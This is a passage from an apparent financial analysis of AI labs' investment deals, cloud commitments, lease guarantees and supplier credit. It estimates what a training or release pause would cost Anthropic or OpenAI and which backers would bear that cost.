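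Under its current deal with Anthropic, made in April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion at once and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon had already lent Anthropic $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares. In a funding round that Anthropic announced in May 2026, Amazon bought another $5 billion of shares. By the end of June, Amazon had invested $18 billion in total, and $15 billion of the $20 billion facility was unused, according to calculations from both companies' filings in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

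Anthropic can draw the remaining $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as it meets capacity milestones, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. But according to Amazon's quarterly report, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the facility opens as Amazon meets targets for delivering computing. It expires 30 months after Anthropic lists its shares, which would be around May 2029. The two descriptions may refer to the same event, since Anthropic's capacity grows when Amazon delivers it. But if the test is delivery, Anthropic could lose funding because Amazon finished a building late, and could still receive funding for capacity it ordered before a halt.

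In April, Google made a larger offer of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion immediately and $30 billion if Anthropic met milestones (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract lets Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. By October, the conditional part had shrunk to $20 billion. Google may have paid the other $10 billion in the May funding round, as Amazon did with part of its facility. Anthropic can request the remaining money until December 2030 if it meets both targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months and conditions under some of its computing contracts with other companies.

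The stock market listing again reduced the conditional part of Google's investment. Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, and each dollar it spent reduced what Anthropic could ask for later. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google bought about $10 billion, leaving $10 billion subject to conditions. Anthropic therefore already has cash that a pause might otherwise have delayed, and a later pause can't take it away.

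On November 18, 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to a table in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nvidia sells no cloud service to Anthropic under this deal, but Microsoft buys Nvidia chips to supply the Azure capacity. Anthropic's commitment was twice the two companies' combined maximum investment and six times Microsoft's alone. Its minimum commitment to Microsoft has since risen to $44.9 billion, about nine times Microsoft's maximum investment.

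| Deal | Invested or firmly promised | Dependent on conditions | Spending promised to the cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13 billion by 2025, partly in credits | None disclosed | $250 billion |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $15 billion | $35 billion, as of February 2026 | $138 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion by June 2026 | $15 billion | At least $110.0 billion |
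| Google and Anthropic | At least $20 billion since March 2026 | $10 billion, after the listing | At least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | Not disclosed | At least $44.9 billion |

Anthropic redacted the numbers that matter most for judging a pause. Rijo found that the exhibits omit Google's revenue targets, the number of capacity units that releases each installment of Amazon's money, several of the prices at which loans convert into shares, and the price of each pod of chips. US rules let a company withhold such details if it treats them as confidential and considers them immaterial to investors. Anthropic discloses that it has historically exceeded Google's revenue targets, but not by how much.

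Whatever the thresholds are, Anthropic would go without at most $25 billion from Amazon and Google if it never met another milestone. It would also keep the shares that money would have bought, as OpenAI would have under Nvidia's abandoned plan. By comparison, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private share sale alongside it, according to Zinner. The milestones probably mattered much more in April, when Amazon's and Google's conditional offers came to $50 billion and Anthropic had not yet raised the money from those share sales.

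### What a revenue target penalizes, and what a capacity milestone penalizes

A revenue target makes it expensive to stop selling, and a capacity milestone makes it expensive to stop building, but neither directly requires a lab to train a more capable model.

Google's targets count revenue over the previous twelve months, so recent growth is only partly reflected. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $17 billion in the third quarter. At the end of 2025, its revenue was running at about $9 billion a year, which suggests roughly $2 billion for the last quarter of that year. Its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was therefore about $35 billion.

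If Anthropic had begun a training pause in October and its revenue had stayed at $17 billion a quarter, its twelve-month total would still have risen to $68 billion by June 2027, as quarters with higher revenue replaced earlier ones. A lab that has grown this fast can stop growing for most of a year before its twelve-month total stops rising. If Google's targets go up every year, the pause could cause the lab to miss later ones, especially if rivals' newer models drew its customers away.

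A release pause shows up much sooner. If Anthropic withdrew every model for one quarter and then recovered completely, the total in June 2027 would be $51 billion instead of $68 billion. The quarter without sales would count toward the total for a year, so it could affect four quarterly tests. Withholding only a new model would reduce the total less, because the old ones would keep earning money.

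Anthropic would not necessarily lose the funding if it missed a target. Google can defer the money tied to revenue, so Anthropic might receive it later if it recovered before December 2030. A deferral does the most harm when a lab is already short of cash, as it may well be after withdrawing its products.

Amazon's capacity milestones would have almost the opposite effect. Anthropic could pause training or even withdraw all its models and still qualify for the next $5 billion, provided it could afford to keep adding capacity. If it stopped expanding, it would stop qualifying for further installments, though perhaps not until Amazon had delivered everything already ordered. Given the expiry date of around May 2029, a halt of several months might cost Anthropic nothing, while a two-year halt could cost it most of the $15 billion.

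The size of each step is unknown, but a hypothetical schedule gives some idea of the incentive. Suppose Anthropic had to add 1.25 gigawatts, a quarter of the 5 gigawatts, for each $5 billion of investment. A gigawatt of Nvidia-based capacity costs $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so Amazon's $5 billion would pay for four or five months of that added capacity. The money might last longer on Amazon's own chips, which are probably cheaper. Either way, Anthropic would have little reason to take capacity it didn't want just to release the investment.

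The two kinds of milestone also put pressure on different people's decisions. A revenue target can give a lab a reason to release a model in March that its safety team wants to hold until May, because the two extra months of sales would count toward that year's target. A capacity milestone is more likely to affect decisions about sites and chip orders, which companies make a year or more earlier. A lab that thinks it may have to withdraw a dangerous model should therefore prefer capacity milestones, while one that wants the option to stop building should prefer revenue targets. Google's financing may include both kinds of milestone, since it also depends on conditions in Anthropic's contracts with other computing suppliers.

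### What Anthropic owes regardless of use

Anthropic has promised to spend much more than the investment still on offer, and these promises don't depend on its progress. The table gives the minimum amounts from the November 2 amendment, as set out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The yearly averages assume even spending over each contract.

| Cloud provider | Minimum spending | Contract period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
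|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | After an unfixed breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
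| Total | $276.2 billion | | About $34 billion | |

All three are take-or-pay commitments. The contracts with Google and Amazon include a true-up, so Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $20 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. A pause would be easier to afford if Amazon settles the account only at the end, because Anthropic could spend little in one year and catch up in the next. If Amazon settles every year, Anthropic would have to pay for the shortfall right away.

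None of the exits in the table applies when a lab itself decides to stop, whatever its reason. Late delivery could still give Anthropic some relief, because its bills rise only as the providers hand over capacity. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

The minimums may also constrain Anthropic less than they seem to. Amazon's contract is for up to 5 gigawatts, but $11 billion a year would pay for only about 1 gigawatt at the cost of Nvidia-based capacity, or somewhat more with Amazon's cheaper chips. If so, Anthropic could take well under half of the 5 gigawatts and still spend enough to avoid a true-up. Once it had passed that level, halting expansion would cost it little under this contract, and pausing training might cost nothing extra if its customers used the chips.

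However, neither a training pause nor a release pause would save any of the $34 billion a year. Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Fixed bills also give a lab an incentive to sell as much as possible, because each extra sale on chips it has already reserved adds little cost. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. A year later it spent 55% of revenue, because sales had grown faster than the cost of capacity it had reserved in advance. Losing sales during a pause would reduce that cost very little. Whether Anthropic could keep paying depends on its cash, which a later section calculates.

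### How $276.2 billion fits into $900.9 billion

News reports have used several totals for Anthropic's commitments. The totals come from different versions of the registration statement, and some of the numbers changed within a week.

| Date of filing | Minimum owed to Google | All purchase and lease obligations | Due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26 | About $114.5 billion | Left blank | Left blank |
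| November 2 | $121.3 billion | $895.4 billion | $69.8 billion |
| November 10 | $121.3 billion | $900.9 billion | $70.7 billion |

The minimums for the three cloud providers make up about 31% of the November 10 total. The other $624.7 billion covers leases and purchases from other suppliers, mostly for computing and related infrastructure, and includes payments as late as 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030.

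Anthropic therefore expects its yearly payments to rise, from $70.7 billion in the first year to an average of about $117 billion over the next three and a quarter years, or $380.9 billion in total. It would owe much more during a pause in 2029 than during one in 2027, unless it renegotiated or ended some of the contracts first.

Anthropic can end some of its computing contracts early. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, for Nvidia-based capacity into 2029. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Zinner. The monthly bill was due to reach about $3.1 billion in December 2026, so ending these contracts would save a lot of money quickly. They are the most flexible of Anthropic's large computing contracts, but SpaceXAI could also cancel them while Anthropic still needed the chips.

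AIStockWire tried to sort Anthropic's contracts by how easily it could leave them. Its ledger covers $671.5 billion, less than the filing's total, and marks $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and $218 billion as partly cancelable. The non-cancelable figure includes $276.2 billion owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so the other $165.5 billion is owed to other suppliers. The classification is AIStockWire's own, but it gives a better idea of what Anthropic would owe after stopping than either $276.2 billion, which is too low, or $900.9 billion, which is probably too high.

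Even the largest total excludes Anthropic's agreement to buy more capacity on Google's own AI chips, from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, but leaves this estimate out of its obligations table because the amount depends on delivery, prices and other conditions. Adding it would bring the total to a little over $1 trillion.

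### What the investors gain when a lab grows

Cloud revenue is the most direct gain, but it is fairly small for these companies. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) divided Anthropic's average yearly commitment to each provider by the provider's revenue and got 4.1% for Google's parent company Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. All three would still be very large companies without Anthropic's business.

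The labs matter more to the providers' backlogs. A backlog is the revenue a company expects from contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, and investors treat it as evidence that new data centers will have customers. AWS's backlog was about $578 billion at the end of September 2026, and Anthropic's minimum equals 19% of that. If Amazon counted OpenAI's $138 billion in full, the two labs would make up about 43%. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog.

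Amazon is spending heavily on the strength of such contracts. It says it spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over the twelve months to September, including spending on new property and equipment, mainly because of AI investment. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If a lab kept its existing contracts but signed no new ones, the backlog wouldn't shrink immediately, but that growth would be harder to achieve.

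The largest gains have come from the shares themselves. Amazon invested $18 billion in Anthropic and valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That valuation is more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, calculated that the two companies would together own about 28% of Anthropic after the listing, for a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion at the offer price of $83.

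These valuations depend partly on the method used. Amazon recorded its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic recorded the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same day. The $15.7 billion gap is larger than a year of Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon.

Changes in the value of a stake can also swing an investor's reported profit. Amazon's operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, yet its net income fell slightly, mainly because it had recorded a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in the earlier quarter. Anthropic records the same rise in its value as an expense, because the notes it owes Amazon become more costly to settle in shares. It recorded $94.3 billion of such charges in the first nine months of 2026. Someone who mistook its reported losses for cash spending would greatly underestimate its ability to pause.

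Amazon therefore stands to gain or lose much more from Anthropic's share price than from its cloud spending. A 10% fall would cost Amazon about $24 billion on paper, which is more than two years of Anthropic's minimum spending. At AWS's usual margin, a 2% fall would outweigh a year's profit from that spending. If investors saw a pause as bad news, Amazon could lose more in a day than it would earn from the contract in several years. But a serious accident involving one of Anthropic's models could lower the share price even more than a pause would, so a large stake also gives Amazon a reason to accept a pause that it thinks would prevent one.

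Amazon and Google can't vote against a pause at Anthropic because they hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust of people with no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Class N shares in the private sale alongside the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). One of them, Broadcom, also finances some of Anthropic's chip rent. To influence Anthropic's decisions, its suppliers therefore have to rely on their contracts and on the lab's need for future money and chips.

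The cloud providers also earn money by selling the labs' models to their customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Amazon has some protection against a release pause because it owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI and sells both companies' models through its Bedrock service. If Anthropic withdrew a model and customers switched to OpenAI's models on Bedrock, Amazon would keep much of the revenue, while Anthropic would still owe Amazon at least $110 billion.

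## How to find who pays if a lab stops: guarantees, leases and supplier credit

A lab that pauses still owes its rent, and another company has often promised to pay the landlord if the lab can't. As of late October 2026, Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, $9.5 billion more than a quarter earlier (International Business Times, *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion*, 2026). Nvidia pays only if certain partners default and other conditions are met, and it had paid nothing by October 25 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25*, 2026).

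The first step is to identify the company that signed the lease or the loan. This is often a company other than the lab, such as a subsidiary with few assets of its own or an AI cloud that rents the building and sells the computing to the lab. If an AI cloud is the tenant, the lab can stop paying the cloud without breaking the lease, and the landlord is affected only if the cloud then can't pay the rent.

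The next step is to find the event that makes the guarantor pay. Insolvency and missed rent are common triggers, but a contract can also name a fall in the tenant's credit rating or a breach of another agreement. The size and timing of the cap also matter, because a guarantee of buildings that don't exist yet may expose the guarantor to very little for years. It is also worth checking whether the guarantor can recover its money from the lab. If it can, the lab still owes about the same amount, but to the guarantor.

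The last step is to find out what the guarantor gets in return. A bank charges a fee and has little interest in how the tenant uses the building. A chipmaker may instead take shares or the exclusive right to supply the site, which gives it a reason to care whether the lab keeps buying.

### OpenAI's leases in Ohio

Nvidia's largest guarantee covers a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia (2026) announced on August 17 that SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, would build and own the data centers and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. The guarantee supports the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option to support about 3.75 more, which would bring the campus to 8 gigawatts. These figures count only the power that reaches the computers. SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 gigawatts of new generation to supply the campus.

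Nvidia (2026) attached the form of the guarantee to the quarterly report it filed nine days later. According to the form, the landlord agreed to sign the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee. OpenAI therefore got the site on Nvidia's credit, even though the tenant's parent company also guarantees the lease.

SB Energy will build in nine phases, and each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for its phase begins. Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts around February 2028. The amount guaranteed grows as SB Energy completes each phase, up to a total of $105 billion, and shrinks over each 20-year lease. Since the guarantees for the early phases will be shrinking before the last phases open, Nvidia's exposure will probably never reach the full $105 billion.

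The cap works out to about $25 billion a gigawatt, less than half of what Nvidia estimates a gigawatt costs to build and equip. The guarantee covers defined portions of the lease and power payments for the site, its electricity supply and the building without its computers, which the industry calls "land, power and shell". OpenAI or its other backers still have to fund the chips.

Nvidia owes the landlord for a loss only if the tenant becomes insolvent or still hasn't paid rent or power bills after the grace period. The landlord must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so. A training pause causes neither, and the guarantee has no trigger for idle chips. Even a release pause doesn't trigger the guarantee as long as OpenAI keeps paying.

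If OpenAI did default, Nvidia would have several choices:

- take over the lease, or name another company to do so
- have the landlord look for a new tenant
- have the landlord sell the property
- let the lease end
- put off the decision for up to a year while covering certain costs

Nvidia can also act earlier. The landlord has to tell it about any default by the tenant, and Nvidia may pay a missed bill on OpenAI's behalf to keep the lease in force. If a release pause left OpenAI short of cash for a few months, Nvidia could pay the rent until sales resumed, though it doesn't have to.

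If OpenAI defaulted before a building was ready for use, Nvidia wouldn't have to cover the loss until the landlord, SB Energy, had finished the building to the agreed standard. Nvidia and SB Energy could also agree to abandon the phase, which would end the guarantee. If OpenAI defaulted in 2027, SB Energy would therefore have to decide whether to keep building after losing its tenant.

### What an invented default would cost

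Nvidia blacked out the formula for the amount it would owe, along with the discount rate. The published definitions do show the main ingredients, which are a guaranteed minimum value for each phase and the cash the landlord receives from a sale, after costs. A simplified version would be:

shortfall = guaranteed minimum value − net sale proceeds, or zero if the proceeds are higher

Suppose one phase has a guaranteed minimum value of $12 billion when its lease starts, falling by $600 million a year. Suppose also that after five years, when the guaranteed value is $9 billion, OpenAI stops paying, the landlord prepares to end the lease, and Nvidia chooses a sale. The table shows three possible outcomes. Its last column assumes that OpenAI is bankrupt and repays 30 cents on the dollar.

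| Net sale proceeds | Nvidia pays the landlord | OpenAI then owes Nvidia | Nvidia's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $6 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $3 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $4.2 billion |

The landlord ends up with at least $9 billion in every row, which is why lenders will finance the building. The landlord can also ask Nvidia for unpaid rent and power bills, but only after using up the tenant's security deposit and any reserve set aside for debt payments.

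OpenAI gets no such protection. Unless Nvidia chooses to delay, the landlord has to pursue the tenant's parent and its insurers while it pursues Nvidia, and whatever it collects from them reduces what Nvidia owes. Nvidia says OpenAI has agreed to reimburse it for certain losses, but warns shareholders that it may not recover them promptly or in full. One reason is that Nvidia can't press its own claim ahead of the landlord's. In the middle row, if OpenAI were solvent and walked away from the building, it would owe $3 billion to its main chip supplier instead of 15 more years of rent to the landlord. It might do that if it would never need the building again, but it is unlikely to do so for a pause of six months or a year.

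### What Nvidia gets for its signature

In exchange for the guarantee, the Ohio site will host only Nvidia's systems for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. At $50 billion to $60 billion a gigawatt, filling 4.25 gigawatts once would cost $213 billion to $255 billion. If half of that went to Nvidia, its first round of sales would total $106 billion to $128 billion, at least as much as the most it could owe under the guarantee. Chips become outdated in far less than 20 years, so Nvidia can hope to fill the same buildings several times. In the announcement, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said OpenAI's data centers there could be "upgraded repeatedly with each new generation".

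Nvidia therefore has more to lose from a pause than a bank that had guaranteed the same rent. If OpenAI paused training for two years, kept paying rent and put off replacing its chips, the bank would lose nothing. Nvidia wouldn't have to pay out on its guarantee either, but it would lose two years of upgrade sales at a site where no competitor could have taken them.

The contract also bars the landlord and tenant from amending the lease without Nvidia's written consent. If OpenAI wanted a rent holiday during a safety pause, it would need Nvidia's agreement as well as SB Energy's. Nvidia might well agree, since a rent holiday could cost it less than a default, but it could ask for something in return, such as a larger chip order afterward.

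The guarantee ends early if OpenAI or its tenant company earns a high enough credit rating, or gives the landlord a guarantee from a suitably rated bank. Nvidia blacked out the rating required. A training pause could raise or lower OpenAI's rating, because the company would spend less but might lose customers later. A release pause would almost certainly delay a better rating and keep Nvidia responsible for longer. If the guarantee ends early, Nvidia no longer risks paying OpenAI's rent, but it would probably remain the only supplier because the exclusivity clause has its own 20-year term.

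*OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) cites press reports that the guarantee, reported as $250 billion in July, had shrunk to less than $120 billion by August 14, three days before the companies signed. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day the July figure came out, as investors worried about circular financing. At the prices Nvidia paid for its own shares around that time, that fall is worth roughly $220 billion, nearly as much as the guarantee then under discussion.

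Shareholders can't have expected Nvidia to lose the full amount. They seem to have worried more that the guarantee meant OpenAI couldn't get the site without help and that demand for Nvidia's chips might be weaker than it looked. That reaction puts some limit on how far a chipmaker can go to keep a customer expanding.

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to its results. At that rate, the full $105 billion would take about five months of profit, and Nvidia would owe it one phase at a time. SB Energy's lenders are well protected as long as Nvidia stays anywhere near this profitable.

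### Nvidia's support for AI clouds

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains the Ohio deal as an extension of how the company buys memory and chip-making capacity. Nvidia uses its size to reserve scarce resources early, and it now also reserves sites and power for its own systems. It does the same for AI clouds, with smaller sums and quite different triggers. The table uses figures from Nvidia's July quarterly report, including the Ohio guarantees it signed in August.

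| Nvidia's commitment | Maximum | When Nvidia has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio lease guarantees | $105 billion | OpenAI's tenant company defaults and the landlord intends to end the lease |
| Lease guarantees for AI clouds | $3.5 billion | An AI cloud defaults on its data center lease |
| Agreements to rent capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion | Nobody else uses the capacity |
| Leases Nvidia means to hand to other companies | $20 billion | The lease starts and no other company has taken it over |

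By late October, total guarantees had risen to $118 billion, while the Ohio cap stayed at $105 billion. Guarantees for other partners must therefore have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months.

The older $3.5 billion works much like an ordinary rent guarantee. AI clouds lease buildings, and Nvidia promises to cover the rent if they default. The amount Nvidia guarantees falls as the clouds pay their landlords over five to seven years. The clouds have also put $712 million in escrow with a third party, so Nvidia's possible loss is closer to $2.8 billion.

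The $36 billion deserves more attention from anyone studying a pause, because Nvidia can owe it even if no one defaults. An AI cloud buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia promises to rent capacity on them. The cloud may stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity. In some cases Nvidia also gets a share of what those customers pay. The arrangement gives the cloud a minimum income, which makes it easier to borrow money for the chips.

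Suppose a lab pays an AI cloud $5 a year to rent chips, and Nvidia has promised to pay the cloud $4 a year for them if no customer rents them. If the lab halts its expansion and lets its contract run out, and nobody else rents the chips, the cloud loses $1 a year and Nvidia starts paying $4 a year for computing it may not need. If the lab instead pauses training while under a take-or-pay contract, it keeps paying the $5 and Nvidia owes nothing.

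The promised payments start at about $6 billion in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028 and rise to $8 billion the next year. Nvidia could use some of the capacity for its own research, for which it has separate agreements with cloud providers worth $29 billion. The $20 billion of leases carry a similar risk, because they last about 15 years and Nvidia expects to pass them to other companies, which will be harder if the likely takers have stopped adding capacity.

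Anthropic may enter the same arrangement through Nscale, the British AI cloud. EconoTimes reported earlier that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars in credit backing for an Nscale data center meant for Anthropic. A reader would need to know whether Nvidia guarantees Nscale's rent to its landlord, Nscale's loans or Anthropic's payments to Nscale. If Nvidia guarantees only the rent, Anthropic could fall behind with Nscale for months before the landlord asked Nvidia to pay. If it guarantees Anthropic's payments, Nscale could ask Nvidia to pay after the first missed bill.

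A supplier can also take warrants on the shares of a company it helps, so it profits if the help works. The warrants Nvidia received from public companies in mid-2026 run for three to five years. Nvidia deferred most of the benefit in its accounts, as companies usually do when they receive payment for something they haven't yet provided. It didn't name the companies or say what it gave them. If Nvidia held warrants on an AI cloud company, it would gain from the growth of a lab renting there through both chip sales and the cloud company's share price.

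### Google's guarantees for Anthropic's data centers

Google has backed leases at sites that Anthropic uses, and these deals involve one more company. In December 2025, the data center developer Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease worth about $7 billion for 245 megawatts at its River Bend campus in Louisiana. The tenant is Fluidstack, an AI cloud company that supplies the computing to Anthropic. Google agreed to cover the lease payments for the full 15 years if Fluidstack didn't make them.

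If Anthropic paused training but kept paying Fluidstack, Hut 8 would be unaffected. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would have to find another customer or pay the rent from its own funds, and Google would cover the rent only if Fluidstack did neither. Anthropic would still owe Fluidstack whatever their contract required. Whether Google could recover the money directly from Anthropic, or only from Fluidstack, depends on agreements between the three companies.

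Google has received equity in the landlord in return for some guarantees. In August 2025 it backed Fluidstack's leases at TeraWulf, another former bitcoin miner, and received warrants that could bring its stake to about 14%. In Louisiana, its bigger interest is probably Anthropic, since Google owns a large stake in the lab and expects at least $121.3 billion of cloud spending from it. The rent on a quarter of a gigawatt is a small risk by comparison, and Google might reasonably pay it for a while to protect the rest of the relationship.

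### Broadcom's notes for Anthropic's chip rent

Most supplier credit is due within months. Nvidia normally expects payment shortly after delivery, but it has given customers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large data center projects. Customers owed it $63 billion at the end of July, up from $38 billion in January.

Broadcom rents chips to Anthropic and also finances the rent. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment and owes Broadcom a fee every quarter. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, Broadcom accepts Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash for those fees, up to a total of $42 billion. Rijo found that Anthropic can never draw the money in cash, so it can't use the notes to pay salaries or other suppliers.

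Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% interest a year. Notes issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period carry 13%. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash either. Each quarter Broadcom adds it to the debt:

debt after n quarters = amount of the note × (1 + yearly rate ÷ 4)ⁿ

After five years, a $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% and to $1.90 billion at 13%. If Anthropic's chip rent is $2 billion a quarter and a breach lasts half a year, Anthropic would issue $4 billion of notes at the higher rate. After five years it would owe $7.6 billion on them instead of $6.2 billion, so the breach would cost it about $1.3 billion. If Anthropic had the full $42 billion outstanding at 9%, interest would add $3.9 billion to the debt in a year.

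Supplier credit makes a short pause easier for a lab. Anthropic could keep using Broadcom's chips through a release pause without finding cash for the rent the notes cover, until it reached the $42 billion limit. But its debt would keep growing with no new sales to offset it, so a long pause would be more expensive than it first looked. The credit also means that a lab's cash payments in a quiet year can greatly understate its computing costs.

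The 13% rate suggests that Broadcom keeps accepting notes during at least some breaches and charges more for the risk. Many lenders would respond more harshly, by refusing credit or taking the chips back.

How much a pause would matter depends on what starts a Breach Period, so anyone estimating the cost of a pause should read the definition of a breach before the interest rate. If only a missed payment or a broken promise under the lease can start one, Anthropic could pause training, and probably stop selling for a time, without paying the higher rate. If the definition includes a test based on revenue or a minimum cash balance, a release pause could make Anthropic fail it within one or two quarters. A cross-default clause, under which breaking one contract counts as breaking another, would also make a Breach Period easier to trigger. A dispute with a landlord in Texas could then raise the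 chip rent owed to Broadcom.

### When the backer's troubles arrive together

Guarantees carry wrong-way risk too, because the guarantor's likely bill grows just as the lab becomes more likely to default.

Suppose the invented Ohio phase, with its guaranteed value of $9 billion, would sell for more than that in four years out of five, when data centers are in demand. In the fifth year the market is poor and it would sell for $4 billion, leaving a shortfall of $5 billion. The average shortfall over the five years is $1 billion. An analyst who puts the chance of a default at 5% and multiplies it by that average would expect Nvidia to lose $50 million.

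But a lab is most likely to default in a poor market, when customers and investors are scarce. If the same 5% chance falls entirely in poor years, Nvidia should expect to lose 5% of $5 billion, or $250 million. That is five times the analyst's estimate, even though the chance of default and the price of the building are unchanged.

Nvidia's other interests would suffer in the same year. It owns shares in OpenAI and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI also owns part of SB Energy, its landlord, so a default would hurt OpenAI's own investment. Nvidia has also ordered years of supply in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to late July, and almost all of that falls due by January 2029. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of it before placing firm orders, though that may cost money. By November its commitments to suppliers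 and customers had reached $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

These supply commitments give Nvidia a stronger reason to want OpenAI to keep growing than the guarantee does, because the guarantee costs nothing unless OpenAI defaults, while unsold chips start to cost money as soon as orders slow. Still, one lab's halt would hurt Nvidia but not threaten its survival, provided other customers kept buying. EconoTimes reported an estimate by Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive by November, that the major frontier labs would contribute about 15% of the company's data center revenue in 2026.

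Totals are a poor guide to this kind of risk. The Federal Reserve's count of more than $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments, for example, can't show which commitments are likely to cost the most just when a customer is failing. The total may also count the same rent three times, because a lab's contract with a cloud provider, the provider's lease on a building and a chipmaker's guarantee of that lease can all depend on it.

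A pause by one lab is the easiest case for a guarantor. If OpenAI stopped training and eventually gave up a building in Ohio while its rivals were still short of computing power, Nvidia could probably find a new tenant at a similar rent and might have no shortfall to cover. The new tenant would have to use Nvidia's chips.

If all the frontier labs paused together, no one would be looking for a building that size, and sale prices would fall. Every guarantor could then owe the largest possible amount while its chip orders also dwindled. But no guarantee would be triggered as long as the labs kept paying rent with revenue from their existing models. The suppliers' exposure would depend on how long that revenue lasted, and they would have good reason to argue against a joint pause before it began.

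## How to estimate what a pause would cost: a worked calculation

Estimating what a pause would cost a lab takes two calculations. The first compares the lab's finances with and without the pause, and the second checks whether the lab can keep paying its bills. Both are needed because a lab can survive a very costly pause, while one already heading for trouble can run out of cash during a pause that costs it almost nothing. Anthropic's stock market filings contain enough detail to attempt both calculations.

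### The formula and the cash test

cost of a pause = revenue lost + milestone funding lost or delayed + penalties and dearer borrowing − spending avoided

The formula compares pausing with carrying on, so it excludes rent the lab owes in both cases, however large it is. Revenue lost includes sales the lab misses after the pause ends because its next model arrives late or its customers have moved to a rival. With take-or-pay contracts, lost revenue is close to lost profit.

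Milestone funding is easy to overcount. If a supplier was going to buy the lab's shares, the lab loses only the cost of waiting, plus any difference between the supplier's price and what another buyer would pay. Shares the lab would have received for almost nothing, such as the AMD shares covered by OpenAI's warrant, count in full.

Penalties and higher borrowing costs include any charge or increase in interest rates that the pause causes. Spending avoided includes only bills the lab no longer has to pay, such as a rental it can cancel, plus any income from chips the pause leaves idle.

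The cash test uses different entries:

cash left = cash at the start + revenue + dependable new funding − payments that stay due − other running costs

This calculation counts the rent in full. It also counts milestone funding that fails to arrive, because a lab can't pay this month's rent with shares it hopes to sell next year. The result has to stay above zero until revenue recovers, which may be well after the pause ends. Neither calculation includes the harm a pause might prevent.

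### Anthropic's figures

| Input | Amount | Basis |
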